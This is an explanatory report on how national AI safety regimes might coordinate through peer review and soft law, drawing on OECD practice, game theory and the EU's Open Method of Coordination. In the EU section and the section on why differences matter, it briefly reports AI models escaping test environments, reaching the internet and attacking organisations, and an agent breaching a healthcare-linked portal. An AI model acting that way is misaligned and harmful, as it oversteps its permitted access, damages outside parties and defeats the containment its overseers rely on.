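# Peer Review and Soft Coordination Between National AI Safety Regimes

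## What is soft coordination, and what is there to coordinate?

In soft coordination, governments bring their policies closer together through shared goals, comparison and exchange, without binding obligations. Ministers agree on an aim, officials compare how each country pursues it, and other governments question a country that falls short rather than taking it to court. Governments have worked this way on issues including employment policy, bank supervision and foreign bribery, and since 2023 they have begun to do so on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence.

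Countries can coordinate their AI safety regimes, which are the laws, institutions and habits they use to find and limit the dangers of AI. Some countries rely mostly on habits. British officials, for example, test unreleased American models because the companies have got used to sharing them, though no statute requires it. Most regimes concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, sorts the risks of these models into malicious use, malfunction (including loss of human control) and wider disruption to society. It also found that most efforts to manage these risks were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into legal requirements.

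### Four regimes in brief

The European Union relies on binding law with fines. Part of its 2024 AI Act sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are headquartered, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties through its AI Office (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). According to Christoph (2026), *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Office can demand documents and, if these leave questions open, evaluate the model itself and ask for the source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the company to fix the problem or, at the extreme, to take the model off the market. A company that withholds documents, refuses access or breaks its other duties risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*Article 101*,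 European Commission consolidated text). For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion.

How much of this works in practice is unclear. Christoph judged the AI Office badly understaffed for its mandate, and the first hard case came almost immediately. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October and was still assessing the replies in early December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Act exempts research, and lawyers have questioned whether it covers accidents that happen before a company offers a model to anyone.

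The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, tests frontier models and publishes research on their risks. Parliament has passed no law on frontier AI, however, so the institute depends on companies to cooperate voluntarily. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in this arrangement. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe, and there is no power to halt a deployment. Two months earlier, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month to submit a model to the institute. Anthropic was free to decline because no British rule required it to submit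 the model.

The US federal government opposes robust regulation of AI. As of late 2025, no federal law or regulation applied to large language models, the kind behind chatbots, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025). President Trump had revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI that January. Some states, including Colorado and California, have passed their own laws. By July 2026, however, the administration was deciding which firms could get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). Because this control rests on requests and relationships, other governments have no written rules to compare with their own.

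China has binding rules and is not part of the main group of testing bodies. Its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a company whose public service could sway opinion to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the state. The measures cover services for the public in mainland China, so they do not apply to use abroad of a model whose developer has published its weights, the trained numbers that let anyone download, run and alter it. The British committee was worried about these open-weight models, which Chinese developers release in growing numbers and which are hard to control after release.

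The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) links government testing bodies. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, by the think tank CFG, lists the EU, the UK, the US, Japan and Singapore among its founding members, but not China. China is less isolated than that suggests, since it nominated an expert to the panel that advised Bengio and colleagues. The US does not appear among that panel's nominating governments.

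### Why the differences matter

People use and misuse AI models everywhere, but most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China. That puts them out of reach of British law, as the Commons committee pointed out, and of the law in nearly every other country. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (a model that acts on computer systems by itself) breached a web portal linked to Australia's healthcare system. Nobody disclosed the breach until September. A parliamentary inquiry then recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents, and giving security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, as Xinhua reported in *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). A company can avoid the early-access condition by training its models in another country.

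Competition for business is the other worry. Suppose two countries would both prefer strict testing, but testing delays launches and costs money. If one goes first, it may lose investment to the other, so each waits, and both end up with weaker rules than either wanted. Faveri and colleagues call the companies' part in this "regulatory venue shopping". The argument is weaker where a government ties its rules to sales instead of location. A company that moves its office from Paris to San Francisco is still subject to the AI Act if it sells in Europe, though it can launch late there or threaten to leave. Fear of losing companies can also shape a law whether or not they would really go, because ministers have to decide before they find out.

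Differences between regimes also hinder governments that want to cooperate. A testing body that can legally demand access to a model holds different information from one that relies on voluntary access, and may not be free to share it. The findings are often commercially sensitive, and some involve national security. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, listed these obstacles in 2024, when the institutes had barely begun to work together.

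### Soft law and its alternatives

Governments that want to act alike can sign a treaty, which becomes binding in international law for each state that ratifies it. An EU regulation such as the AI Act goes further. It applies directly to companies as well as governments in every member state, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase fines imposed under it. Soft law consists of agreed rules or guidance that no court or authority can enforce, such as a declaration, a code of conduct or a technical standard. Soft coordination is the work of producing and maintaining soft law through meetings, comparisons, reports and shared tests.

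| | EU regulation | Treaty | Soft coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has legal duties | Companies and member states | States that ratify | Nobody |
| Who judges compliance | The Commission, national authorities and courts | The parties, sometimes a tribunal | Officials and experts of other countries, if anyone |
| Price of falling short | Fines, loss of the market | A breach of international law, with remedies that vary | Criticism, embarrassment, loss of influence |
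| AI example | The AI Act | None that makes states test frontier models alike | The Network |

The line between hard and soft coordination is less clear than in the table, because refusing to sign a voluntary code can still have consequences. The EU has such a code for makers of general-purpose models, the Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta did not. Christoph notes that the Commission has said non-signatories can expect more requests for information. Article 101 of the AI Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under such codes into account when it sets a fine.

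Soft coordination includes peer review, which examines governments, and joint testing, which examines AI models. In a peer review, officials or experts from other countries assess one country's policy or practice against a standard the group has agreed on, and usually publish their findings. This has little in common with the peer review of academic papers. In a joint testing exercise, several institutes test the same AI models and compare their methods and results. Such an exercise can reveal a lot about the models without showing whether any of the governments involved would act on a bad result.

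AI safety institutes run these tests. They are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, though some have dropped "safety" from their names, as the British one did in 2025. *AI Safety Institutes* lists three functions for them: evaluating AI systems, doing basic research, and passing information between governments, companies and scientists. The institutes differ greatly in funding and role. In 2024 the British institute had £100 million in funding and its American counterpart had $10 million for the year, by CFG's count. The EU assigned the role to its AI Office, which is also a regulator, and CFG doubted that one office could both win companies' trust and police them.

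### Four levels of convergence

People usually judge whether soft coordination has worked by counting adoptions, such as how many countries have an institute or have signed a declaration. *Clarifying Convergence* (2001), by the public administration scholar Christopher Pollitt, criticized this habit in studies of the business-style government reforms of the 1980s and 1990s. The OECD had published tables with an asterisk for each country that had adopted a given reform. Pollitt complained that nobody could tell whether one asterisk was equivalent to another, or whether a country had embraced the reform or only dabbled in it.

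Pollitt proposed distinguishing four stages, in which countries may come to talk alike, decide alike, work alike, and get similar results. Any of these can happen without the next. For example, after Britain and France adopted citizen's charters, which set out what the public could expect from public services, Italy launched its own in 1993. Its effect was so weak that the government relaunched it in 1995, and in a 1998 survey most Italians could not remember having heard of it. A table of which countries had adopted charters would have counted Italy as an adopter throughout.

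AI safety regimes can likewise converge at four levels: stated goals, methods, rules and results, which correspond to Pollitt's talk, practice, decisions and results. Methods come before rules here because, in AI, shared testing tools have often arrived before any law that requires a test.

Stated goals are the easiest to find. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the US and China both agreed to a declaration on the risks of AI, as Newswav reported at the time. In November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked all nations to rally behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A government could endorse that principle without changing anything it does.

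Methods are how officials test and assess models. The best example is Inspect, the British institute's free testing software. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, some of them in the US. A shared tool makes it possible to compare one country's findings with another's, but countries that use it can still differ on which models they test and what score should stop a release.

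National rules on incident reporting seem able to converge but have not yet done so. The AI Act requires makers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Commons committee listed the lack of such a duty among Britain's ten gaps. After the healthcare breach, OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the Australian inquiry that the company would support a mandatory scheme there. If Britain and Australia both legislate, three regimes will have similar rules on this point.

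The other levels serve to produce results, such as fewer dangerous models on the market, fewer breaches and faster warnings. Disclosure time would be a fair measure. Australians waited about three months to hear of the June breach, and convergence in results would make that wait short in every country, whatever its laws. Results are also the hardest level to observe because, as Bengio and colleagues stress, evidence about AI risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess.

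Countries can agree closely at one level of coordination and much less at the next, as Britain and the United States show. In 2024 they agreed to build evaluations together, run joint tests on publicly accessible models and exchange staff. American evaluators use British software. No two countries looked closer on goals and methods. But in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British institute until US agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to be sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to the Reuters story *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

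The administration dropped the request in October, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. During that time, the shared goals and software were of little use for testing new American models, because neither country had a rule entitling the institute to see them. Neither has one now, so another request from Washington could cause another interruption.

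## How does a peer review work, and why would a government act on it?

When the White House asked companies to withhold models from the British institute, other governments had no agreed process for asking why. They do have one for foreign aid, trade and economic policy. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based group of mostly rich democracies, has used peer review since its founding and carries out dozens of reviews a year. Fabrizio Pagani of the OECD's legal directorate wrote in *Peer Review* (2002) that the aim is to help the reviewed state improve its policies, adopt good practice and meet agreed standards.

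A peer review goes further than a fact-finding mission, which establishes what happened in a particular case, because reviewers also judge how well a government is doing. It also involves more exchange than the reporting some treaties require, in which states send periodic reports for an independent body to read. Reviewers ask the government questions, get answers and ask again.

### One review from start to finish

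*L'examen par les pairs* (2003), the OECD's French version of Pagani's study, adds an account of how the OECD's Development Assistance Committee works. In this committee, governments that give foreign aid review one another's programmes. One review takes about six months.

A peer review starts from a standard that the members have already accepted. Most OECD reviews use recommendations and guidelines that the members wrote together. Others use numerical indicators or the binding rules of a treaty. The aid committee combines its own principles with the targets that the donor under review has set for itself, and checks what happened to the recommendations from the last review. Pagani thought prior agreement on the standard was essential, because a government that never accepted it can withdraw partway through.

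The donor then describes its own work by sending in policy documents and answering a questionnaire, which the secretariat (the OECD's permanent staff) writes and sends out four to eight weeks before each visit. This stage is perhaps as useful as the later ones. Hortense Jongen, a political scientist who studied the OECD's reviews of foreign bribery, reports in *Peer review and compliance with international anti-corruption norms* (2021) that simply getting different departments together to fill in the questionnaire was a key moment of learning for them.

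The secretariat picks two other members of the committee as examiners, and they then travel with its staff to one or two of the countries that receive the donor's aid, usually for about a week each. They meet local officials, people the projects are meant to help, civil society groups and other donors. The donor chooses which countries they visit, after consulting the secretariat, and pays part of the cost. After these visits, the team spends four or five days in the donor's capital, where it questions the aid ministry and often meets members of parliament, charities and sometimes academics with complaints.

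The secretariat drafts a report, with one part analysing the donor's performance and another giving conclusions and recommendations. All members receive the draft three or four weeks before they meet in Paris to discuss it. At the meeting, the examiners lead the questioning, other members join in, and the donor's officials have to answer in front of people who do the same job in their own countries.

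A day later the donor can propose changes to the text, supported by facts, and the examiners and secretariat go through them. In most OECD reviews the committee then adopts the report by consensus, or only takes note of it. The committee's chair issues a press release and the OECD publishes the report.

Under the committee's current method, the donor's management writes a response to the recommendations after the review, and a mid-term review looks at progress. The OECD describes both as "highly encouraged", so a donor could presumably skip them. When the OECD presented its 2011 review of Spain, it said that a country faces no sanctions if it ignores the advice. But the country is reviewed again, about every four years at that time, and the next team will have the old recommendations on file.

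The secretariat does a large share of the work, and Pagani thought its staff might know the substance best. But a finding from examiners sent by two fellow donor governments is harder to dismiss as the opinion of bureaucrats in Paris.

### What differs between reviews

Pagani found that OECD peer reviews share common elements but follow no standard procedure, and some of the differences between reviews probably matter a good deal for whether anyone acts on a report.

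One question is whether the country under review can block the report. Reports are normally adopted by consensus, which formally gives every member a veto. Yet Pagani also held that the reviewed country must not be allowed to oppose all or part of the final report, and saw its attempts to influence the result as the greatest threat to a review's credibility. A committee can follow both rules only if everyone understands that the reviewed country won't use its veto. In the OECD's Working Group on Bribery, whose reviews Jongen studied, the reviewed state can't block the report or its recommendations. But a government is more likely to carry out conclusions it helped to shape, so shutting it out too far makes it less likely to act on them.

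A review can stick to prose, or it can grade countries, rank them and publicly name the worst. Rankings attract more attention than prose, since a newspaper can print a league table and a minister can't easily explain away being last. But a government that expects a bad mark has good reason to give reviewers less information. Pagani supported rankings only where countries had clearly defined and accepted the rules of the game, and warned that otherwise a review turns into a diplomatic quarrel over a few places in the table. Universitat Pompeu Fabra's *OECD and harder governance* adds that more "blaming and shaming" may alienate the government under review and lose the trust that reviewers depend on for information.

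Review systems differ in who does the examining. At the OECD, examiners usually come from member governments by rotation and act as official representatives, though some serve in a personal capacity. In the African Peer Review Mechanism, according to a UN comparison of review systems, the reviewing body is a committee of heads of state, and a national council prepares the self-assessment with help from local think tanks. Observers found the first reviews of members' trade plans at APEC, the Asia-Pacific forum, ineffective because they lacked objective benchmarks and independent scrutiny. In 2001 APEC attached an independent expert to each review team. According to ABAC's *Peer Review/Action Plan Process for Capital Market Development in APEC*, a 2006 draft for the forum's business advisers, this and more open discussion made the reviews more useful.

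Jongen cites research by Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten, who found that strategic partners criticise each other less in peer reviews but take each other's criticism more seriously. A review by rivals might be blunter but have less effect.

Reviews also differ in what happens afterwards. The aid committee relies on encouragement. The bribery group won't let a country move to the next phase of review until it has adequately carried out the earlier recommendations, and it can order a repeat evaluation, then another. One delegate told Jongen that a repeat would be "the very worst of the bad things that could happen to us". The group can also write to the responsible minister or send a mission. All these measures are sanctions of a kind, though they take up officials' time rather than money.

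### From a report to a change of policy

After a committee adopts a critical report, the government named in it can still decide to do nothing, so somebody has to give that government a reason to act.

A government might act on a peer review because it learns something from it. A ministry may fall short because it misread an obligation, lacks the staff, or has never seen the problem handled better, and telling it how others do it can be enough. Some treaty scholars, whom Jongen calls the management school, hold that most non-compliance is inadvertent and that punishing it is useless at best. In Jongen's 2015 survey of people involved in the bribery group, just under 70% of respondents said that the reviews produced mutual learning to a large extent or completely. That figure is probably biased upward, since 74 of the 192 people surveyed chose to reply and they were judging their own forum.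 It is still a fair sign that insiders found some value in the sessions.

These officials also find it embarrassing to return to a room of colleagues with nothing to report. In the survey, 76.1% thought the group put peer pressure on states to a large extent or completely, and nine in ten of the delegates who answered felt pressure themselves to act on its recommendations. Interviewees described tense meetings. But according to Jongen, peer pressure often weakens before it reaches the rest of the government. The official who feels it often can't change the policy. A justice ministry that sends delegates to Paris may cooperate, while a finance ministry that sends none hardly notices.

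A published report can get round that obstacle because domestic critics, such as opposition politicians, auditors and newspapers, can quote foreign officials who have no stake in the local dispute. Reformers inside government can use it too. Pagani notes that national officials sometimes welcome a review as a way to stimulate changes they already want. In AI, the Commons committee that listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements would be likely to use such a report.

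But this route depends on public attention. Only 51.4% of Jongen's respondents thought the group generated much public pressure, and one delegate recalled telling the government about a negative evaluation that "hardly caused a stir". A scandal can attract that attention overnight. So can an economic crisis, according to *Can economic surveillance make a difference*, a 2013 analysis of the OECD's economic advice. It found that this advice could lead to reform even when backed only by peer pressure, and that peer review was especially useful for building support in countries in crisis. A government in a crisis is often looking for reforms anyway, so the advice may affect which reform it picks more than whether it reforms.

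Markets can react as well. If lenders or investors take a bad report as a warning, they charge more or go elsewhere, and a finance minister who had ignored the subject starts to take an interest. Some of Jongen's interviewees feared damage to their country's business climate and foreign investment. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, uses this fear far more deliberately when it blacklists countries.

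Finally, a good review may give a country access to benefits. Some OECD bodies make review a condition of taking part. Delegates in the bribery group believed that other countries would be slower to help an uncooperative country's prosecutors with evidence, a loss that investigators would soon notice. Withholding such help is easier than imposing a fine, because the other countries need only decline to share.

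Jongen notes that it is hard to show a review caused a reform, because the government may already have been planning the reform and several bodies may have been reviewing that government at once. Jongen therefore studied what participants thought of the process and made no causal claims. Conzelmann (2023), in *Peer reviews*, compared three OECD reviews and found that direct effects were limited but indirect ones were possible.

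### Is learning enough?

Charles Sabel, a law professor at Columbia, and the political scientist Jonathan Zeitlin make the most developed case for relying on learning. In *Learning from Difference* (2007), they describe a pattern in European Union rulemaking that they call experimentalist governance. Member states and EU institutions jointly set broad goals, such as full employment or water in good condition, along with measures of progress. National ministries and regulators pursue the goals in their own ways, and in return they report their results and let others compare them. After some rounds, everyone revises the goals and measures based on what they have learned.

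On this view, differences between countries are useful. If nobody yet knows the best way to get the long-term unemployed into work, letting twenty countries try different policies produces twenty results to compare, instead of committing them all to one guess. Sabel and Zeitlin (2012), in *Experimentalist Governance*, later argued that the method especially suits problems that cross borders, because no sovereign exists to set common goals and local conditions vary so much that fixed uniform rules are even harder to adopt and enforce than within one country.

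The argument fits AI testing better than most subjects, since the methods are young and no government can be confident that its own are right. But it assumes that the participants want the goal and are unsure only how to reach it. In *The Open Method of Coordination* (2003), the political scientist Claudio Radaelli accepted that a system built on incentives to learn can in principle do without sanctions, but objected that its admirers treated policy-makers as truth-seekers, when learning in politics is largely about power. Once officials pick indicators and hold up some countries as models, other countries face pressure to change, and their governments have a motive to dispute the indicators. Even where EU officials came to share ideas about what works, Radaelli saw no matching convergence in national decisions. The next section covers that record.

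Sceptics go further and argue that soft methods work only where law or sanctions stand behind them. They assume that a government complies when the benefits outweigh the costs, so a review that changes neither will have no effect. The bribery group fits their argument well. Its members have signed a binding convention, and Article 12 of that convention provides for the monitoring. Jongen found that delegates most often talked about peer pressure in connection with the threat of a repeat evaluation or of some step that the public at home would notice. In several cases the threat alone led to at least minimal efforts.

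This is too strong as a universal claim. The OECD's economic advice has no treaty penalty behind it, and the 2013 analysis, which also compared the OECD with more legalised organisations, concluded that people can overstate the difference between hard and soft law. Sanctions are also a poor remedy when a government lacks staff or expertise. The sceptics' case is stronger where a government knows exactly what the standard requires and profits from falling short. Zeitlin seems to have moved some way towards their view, judging by the subtitle of Zeitlin and Rangoni (2025), *How the European Union Reconciles Uniform Regulation with Legitimate Diversity*, which refers to a "tighter" experimentalist architecture.

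### Verdier on conflicting interests

Pierre-Hugues Verdier, a law professor, distinguished these cases in 2009 when writing about networks of national regulators. Bank supervisors meet in the Basel Committee, securities regulators in IOSCO, and competition authorities in a network of their own. They agree on standards without a treaty, and some legal scholars had begun to see this as a new form of world governance. Verdier summarised the reply to them in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), on the international law blog Opinio Juris.

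According to this argument, a regulator at an international meeting still answers to a legislature, a minister and an industry at home, so it can't choose a policy just because it is best for the world. When a proposed standard would help some countries and hurt others, the regulators split along national lines. Diplomats can settle such splits by trading concessions on one subject for concessions on another, but a bank supervisor has nothing to offer outside banking. So the network weakens the standard or adopts the one that the most powerful states prefer. Domestic firms then press their own regulator to apply the standard loosely, and the network can't detect or punish this, so the agreement tends to unravel over time.

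Verdier's case studies showed coordination both working and breaking down. Regulators from developed markets coordinated well on securities fraud, and competition authorities reduced conflicts and delays in reviewing international mergers, because everyone gained in both cases. The Basel Committee's rules on capital, the cushion that banks must hold against losses, raised capital levels around the world in the early 1990s. But banks gradually won looser treatment from their national regulators, and the Committee was essentially powerless to stop it.

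*Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), a reply on the same blog by a defender of networks, lists achievements that include mutual recognition of drug regulation, accounting standards and bank capital. The two sides judged the bank capital agreement differently. Capital levels did rise, even though the agreement had no legal force, and a standard that holds for a few years may be worth having. For a government worried about safety, the later years matter more, because competition keeps weakening the standard after ministers have agreed to it.

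Blair Comley, an Australian Treasury official and former vice-chair of the OECD committee that reviews economies, took a similar view in a speech published by the Treasury, *Peer review in the context of regional …*. Comley said reviews teach officials, support domestic reformers and apply pressure, and added that pressure rarely works against what a country sees as its national interest.

### Choosing a testing method

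Two small games make Verdier's distinction exact. They are simplifications, with payoffs in arbitrary units.

In the matching game, two countries each choose a method for testing AI models, A or B. They gain only if they choose the same one, because they can't compare results from different methods. Method A is somewhat better. In each cell, country 1's payoff comes first.

| | Country 2 picks A | Country 2 picks B |
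|---|---|---|
| Country 1 picks A | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Country 1 picks B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both countries use A, neither wants to change, since a country that moves to B alone drops from 3 to 0. If both use B, a country that moves to A alone drops from 2 to 0, so the two can get stuck on B even though both know A is better.

The two countries can move from B to A by talking. If country 1 announces that it will switch to A next year, country 2 has no reason to suspect a trick, because country 1 would only hurt itself by announcing A and then using B. Country 2 doesn't need to be sure, either. If it thinks country 1 will use A with probability p, then A earns it 3p on average and B earns it 2(1 − p), so A is the better choice whenever p is above 40%. A meeting and a joint statement should be enough to raise p above that level, and nobody has to monitor the agreement afterwards.

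The game gets harder if the countries disagree about which method is better. Suppose country 1 gets 3 from A and 2 from B, and country 2 gets the reverse. Whatever they choose will still last, because leaving earns nothing. But they may argue for a long time before choosing, and the country whose method the others most need to match will probably get its way. This is one of Verdier's two distributive outcomes, the standard of the powerful, and it can happen without any ill will.

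### Choosing how strict to be

The strictness game puts numbers on the worry that countries will compete for business by weakening their safety rules.

| | Country 2 strict | Country 2 lax |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 strict | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Country 1 lax | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If country 2 is strict, country 1 gets 4 by being lax and 3 by being strict. If country 2 is lax, country 1 gets 1 by being lax and 0 by being strict. So country 1 does better by being lax whatever country 2 does. The same is true for country 2, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 if both had been strict. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Jongen uses the same comparison for foreign bribery, where companies from countries that don't enforce the law have an edge over companies from countries that do.

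Announcements are worthless here because country 2 knows that country 1 would say it will be strict whatever it really intends. Country 1 benefits from having a strict neighbour in either case, so it always wants country 2 to believe the announcement.

Adding a peer review exposes a lax country with probability p, and exposure lowers that country's payoff by c, whether through shame, lost investment or lost access to something. The average loss from being lax is therefore pc. Against a strict neighbour, the payoff is 4 − pc for being lax and 3 for being strict, so strictness is at least as good when pc is 1 or more. Against a lax neighbour, the payoffs are 1 − pc and 0, which gives the same condition. With a 25% chance of exposure, c has to be at least 4, which is as large as the whole payoff from undercutting a strict neighbour without a review. With a 50% chance, c has to be at least 2,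 and with a 10% chance, at least 10.

Visits, interviews with critics and a ban on blocking the report all raise p. Publication, rankings, repeat evaluations and market reactions raise c. Because p and c multiply, a thorough report that nobody reads achieves nothing, and neither does a harsh penalty that no one ever triggers. Even if exposure is certain, c must still reach 1. Raising c can also lower p, if a harsher penalty leads governments to hide more.

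Strictness can also survive without any penalty if the countries deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose each stays strict as long as the other does, and both turn lax for good once either cheats. Let d be the weight a government gives next year compared with this one. Staying strict is worth 3/(1 − d), while cheating is worth 4 this year and 1 every year after, or 4 + d/(1 − d). Staying strict is worth at least as much as cheating when d is at least a third, which requires little patience. That assumes the neighbour finds out within a year. If it takes two, the cheating government gets 4 in both years, and d must be at least 0.58. A government that expects to lose the next election may not be that patient. So a review can help simply by detecting cheating sooner. Jongen describes this benefit in writing that monitoring reassures states that their peers are keeping their word.

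Learning can change the payoffs. The payoff of 4 for a lax country is correct only if its laxity does it no harm. If a review convinces its ministers that weak testing will cause accidents at home, and they put the expected damage at more than 1, strict rules become the better choice whatever the neighbour does. Sabel and Zeitlin's approach has the most to offer here, because some of the apparent conflict between countries may come from their misjudging their own interests.

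### Which game is AI safety?

Much of the technical work resembles the matching game. Institutes want to run tests in compatible software, describe evaluations in the same terms and report results in a form that others can reuse. Several national institutes use Britain's Inspect, and enforcement isn't needed to explain why. A common scale for incidents would be similar. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points to the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents, which lets countries interpret an event quickly without arguing over terms during a crisis. Countries will prefer different scales, and the country with the most developers or the most used software will have an advantage in setting them, but few will want to leave a scale once they have chosen it.

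Decisions that cost a company money resemble the strictness game. They include requiring access to a model before release, setting the test score that should stop a launch, and holding a product back while officials look into a bad result. Mengesha describes a similar problem, in which everyone shares the benefits of caution but the costs fall on whoever slows down, which encourages free-riding. Companies face the same temptation. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's proposals would allow it to lower required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them, which amounts to being strict as long as the others are.

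Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. Mengesha cites laboratory games modelled on climate change, in which players had to contribute enough to keep the group from crossing a catastrophic threshold. When they didn't know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. Governments face the same kind of uncertainty, because nobody knows at what capability a frontier model becomes too dangerous to release.

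Incident reporting falls into both categories. Agreeing on a form and a definition of an incident is a matching problem, but reporting an incident that reflects badly on a national champion is not, because the country that discloses first takes the blame while its competitors learn from the mistake at no loss to themselves.

Progress on testing methods can still help make governments stricter. If two institutes test the same model with the same tools, a government that overlooks a bad result runs a greater risk that someone abroad will notice. If the chance of exposure rises from 25% to 50%, exposure needs to be only half as damaging to deter the government. This helps only with models that a second institute can access. For unreleased models, access depends on the companies and, as the 17 days in autumn 2026 showed, on Washington.

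Both games also treat the countries as equals, but in AI they aren't. A country without a frontier developer gives up little by being strict, apart from some investment and perhaps late access to new products. It also has little to withhold from a lax country. The United States and China face most of the temptation to be lax and hold most of the information a review would need. A review that worked well among twenty governments with nothing to hide would not change the strictness game between those two.

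## Did the EU's Open Method of Coordination make national policies alike?

The EU's Open Method of Coordination (OMC) combines peer review with common goals, indicators and national reports, in fields where the EU has little power to legislate. In 2003, when the method was only three years old, Radaelli saw shared ideas but no matching convergence in national decisions. Governments have since used the method on subjects from unemployment to culture, and evaluators have had time to check whether national policies grew closer.

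### The cycle and its variants

EU governments were coordinating some policies before the method was named. The Maastricht Treaty gave them common economic guidelines in the 1990s, and the Amsterdam Treaty of 1997 led to a European Employment Strategy. In Lisbon in March 2000, heads of government set out to make the EU the world's most competitive knowledge-based economy by 2010. Part of that goal lay outside the EU's powers, and governments disagreed about what a common employment or social policy should contain. Borrás and Radaelli (2010), in *Recalibrating the Open Method of Coordination*, argue that governments in this position tend to agree on a procedure because they can then keep talking without settling the substance.

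The procedure that governments defined at Lisbon is a cycle in which ministers agree on EU-wide guidelines or targets, and each government writes a national programme with its own targets. The Commission and the other governments then compare national reports, using common indicators and peer review, before ministers revise the guidelines. In employment, according to the Tavistock Institute's *The Analysis of Impacts of Benchmarking and the eEurope Actions* (2005), every government submitted a National Action Plan each October, and officials tracked progress on some 100 indicators, from unemployment to childcare availability. In 2005, after complaints about poor results, governments moved to a three-year cycle and shifted towards talks between the Commission and individual governments, which left less room for peer review.

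In other fields, governments used the parts of the method that suited them, so a finding about one version may not hold for another. They applied it to social inclusion from 2000, pensions from 2001 and health care from 2004. In research, they aimed to spend 3% of GDP on research and development, and national officials held four rounds of exchanges and country reviews between 2003 and 2008. For the information society, the EU's two action plans, eEurope 2002 and eEurope 2005, included league tables of countries but did not require governments to submit national plans. Governments extended the method to culture in 2008 without targets, league tables or peer reviews. National experts met about six times over 18 months and wrote a report on good practice.

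### Similar plans, different policies

The Commission hoped that the eEurope league tables would push slower countries to catch up. It hired the London-based Tavistock Institute, with partners in Helsinki and Milan, to find out whether the method was working. The evaluators read documents and interviewed officials in all 25 countries that were then EU members. They then studied ten countries in more depth, including Finland, Greece, Slovakia and Britain, and checked their findings with people there.

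National strategies looked alike. Most countries had one that followed eEurope to some extent, and newer members often built theirs on it. But what governments did varied so much that the evaluators thought it would be hard to tell that any two countries had started from the same agenda. Officials told them that eEurope was too general to require anything specific. Governments acted where they had direct control, such as by putting schools online, but struggled to get private businesses to change.

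Shaming governments had little effect, partly because the targets were too broad for a bad mark to show a minister what to fix. Praising the leaders perhaps worked a little better. The evaluators thought the tables might have sped up progress in general, but the gap between member states did not shrink. An internal Commission review also found the differences still as wide as in 2000, and noted that governments had always been reluctant to supply information on their own progress. In Pollitt's terms, eEurope brought countries' stated goals together and modestly changed their methods by giving them some common measurements, but their policies and results stayed about as far apart as before.

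The evaluators did find conditions in which eEurope changed what a government did. It helped if the country had no policy yet, the action was narrow and specific, other EU money was available for the same purpose, or ministries knew they needed to coordinate better. Many countries arguably have no policy on frontier AI yet. But the evaluators thought that eEurope had probably already had its main effects after five years, and that more rounds of targets would achieve less and less. If AI is similar, common guidelines will matter most before governments have settled their own approach.

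Results in other fields were no better. According to the European Commission's *2026 European Semester* (2026), the EU still spent only 2.2% of its GDP on research and development in 2024, a quarter of a century after the Lisbon summit. In social policy, Borrás and Radaelli report that Milena Büchs compared the late 1990s with the late 2000s and found that, on average, social spending fell, poverty and inequality rose, and labour market policies stayed the same. The main change was in language, as governments adopted words such as "flexicurity", meaning flexible employment rules combined with security for workers. Poverty might have risen further without the OMC, so these averages don't show whether it worked.

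### What participants learned

The culture groups had no targets, so they are a better test of learning than of convergence. In *"A few sparks of inspiration"?*, Mattocks studied three groups that worked between 2011 and 2014 on cultural diversity, dialogue between cultures and access to the arts. Mattocks interviewed 30 people, including Commission and Council officials, national experts and invited speakers, and observed a two-day meeting of one group.

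The only policy change found was in Lithuania, which launched a new cultural diversity policy in 2015. Experts said the group had contributed to its section on intercultural dialogue, but a separate EU programme on integrating Roma people also encouraged this kind of change. In another country, a study visit led ministry and regional officials to meet for the first time, and they continued working together. Many experts valued the new contacts most. One government official described most of the wider process as "blah blah blah" with a few sparks of inspiration.

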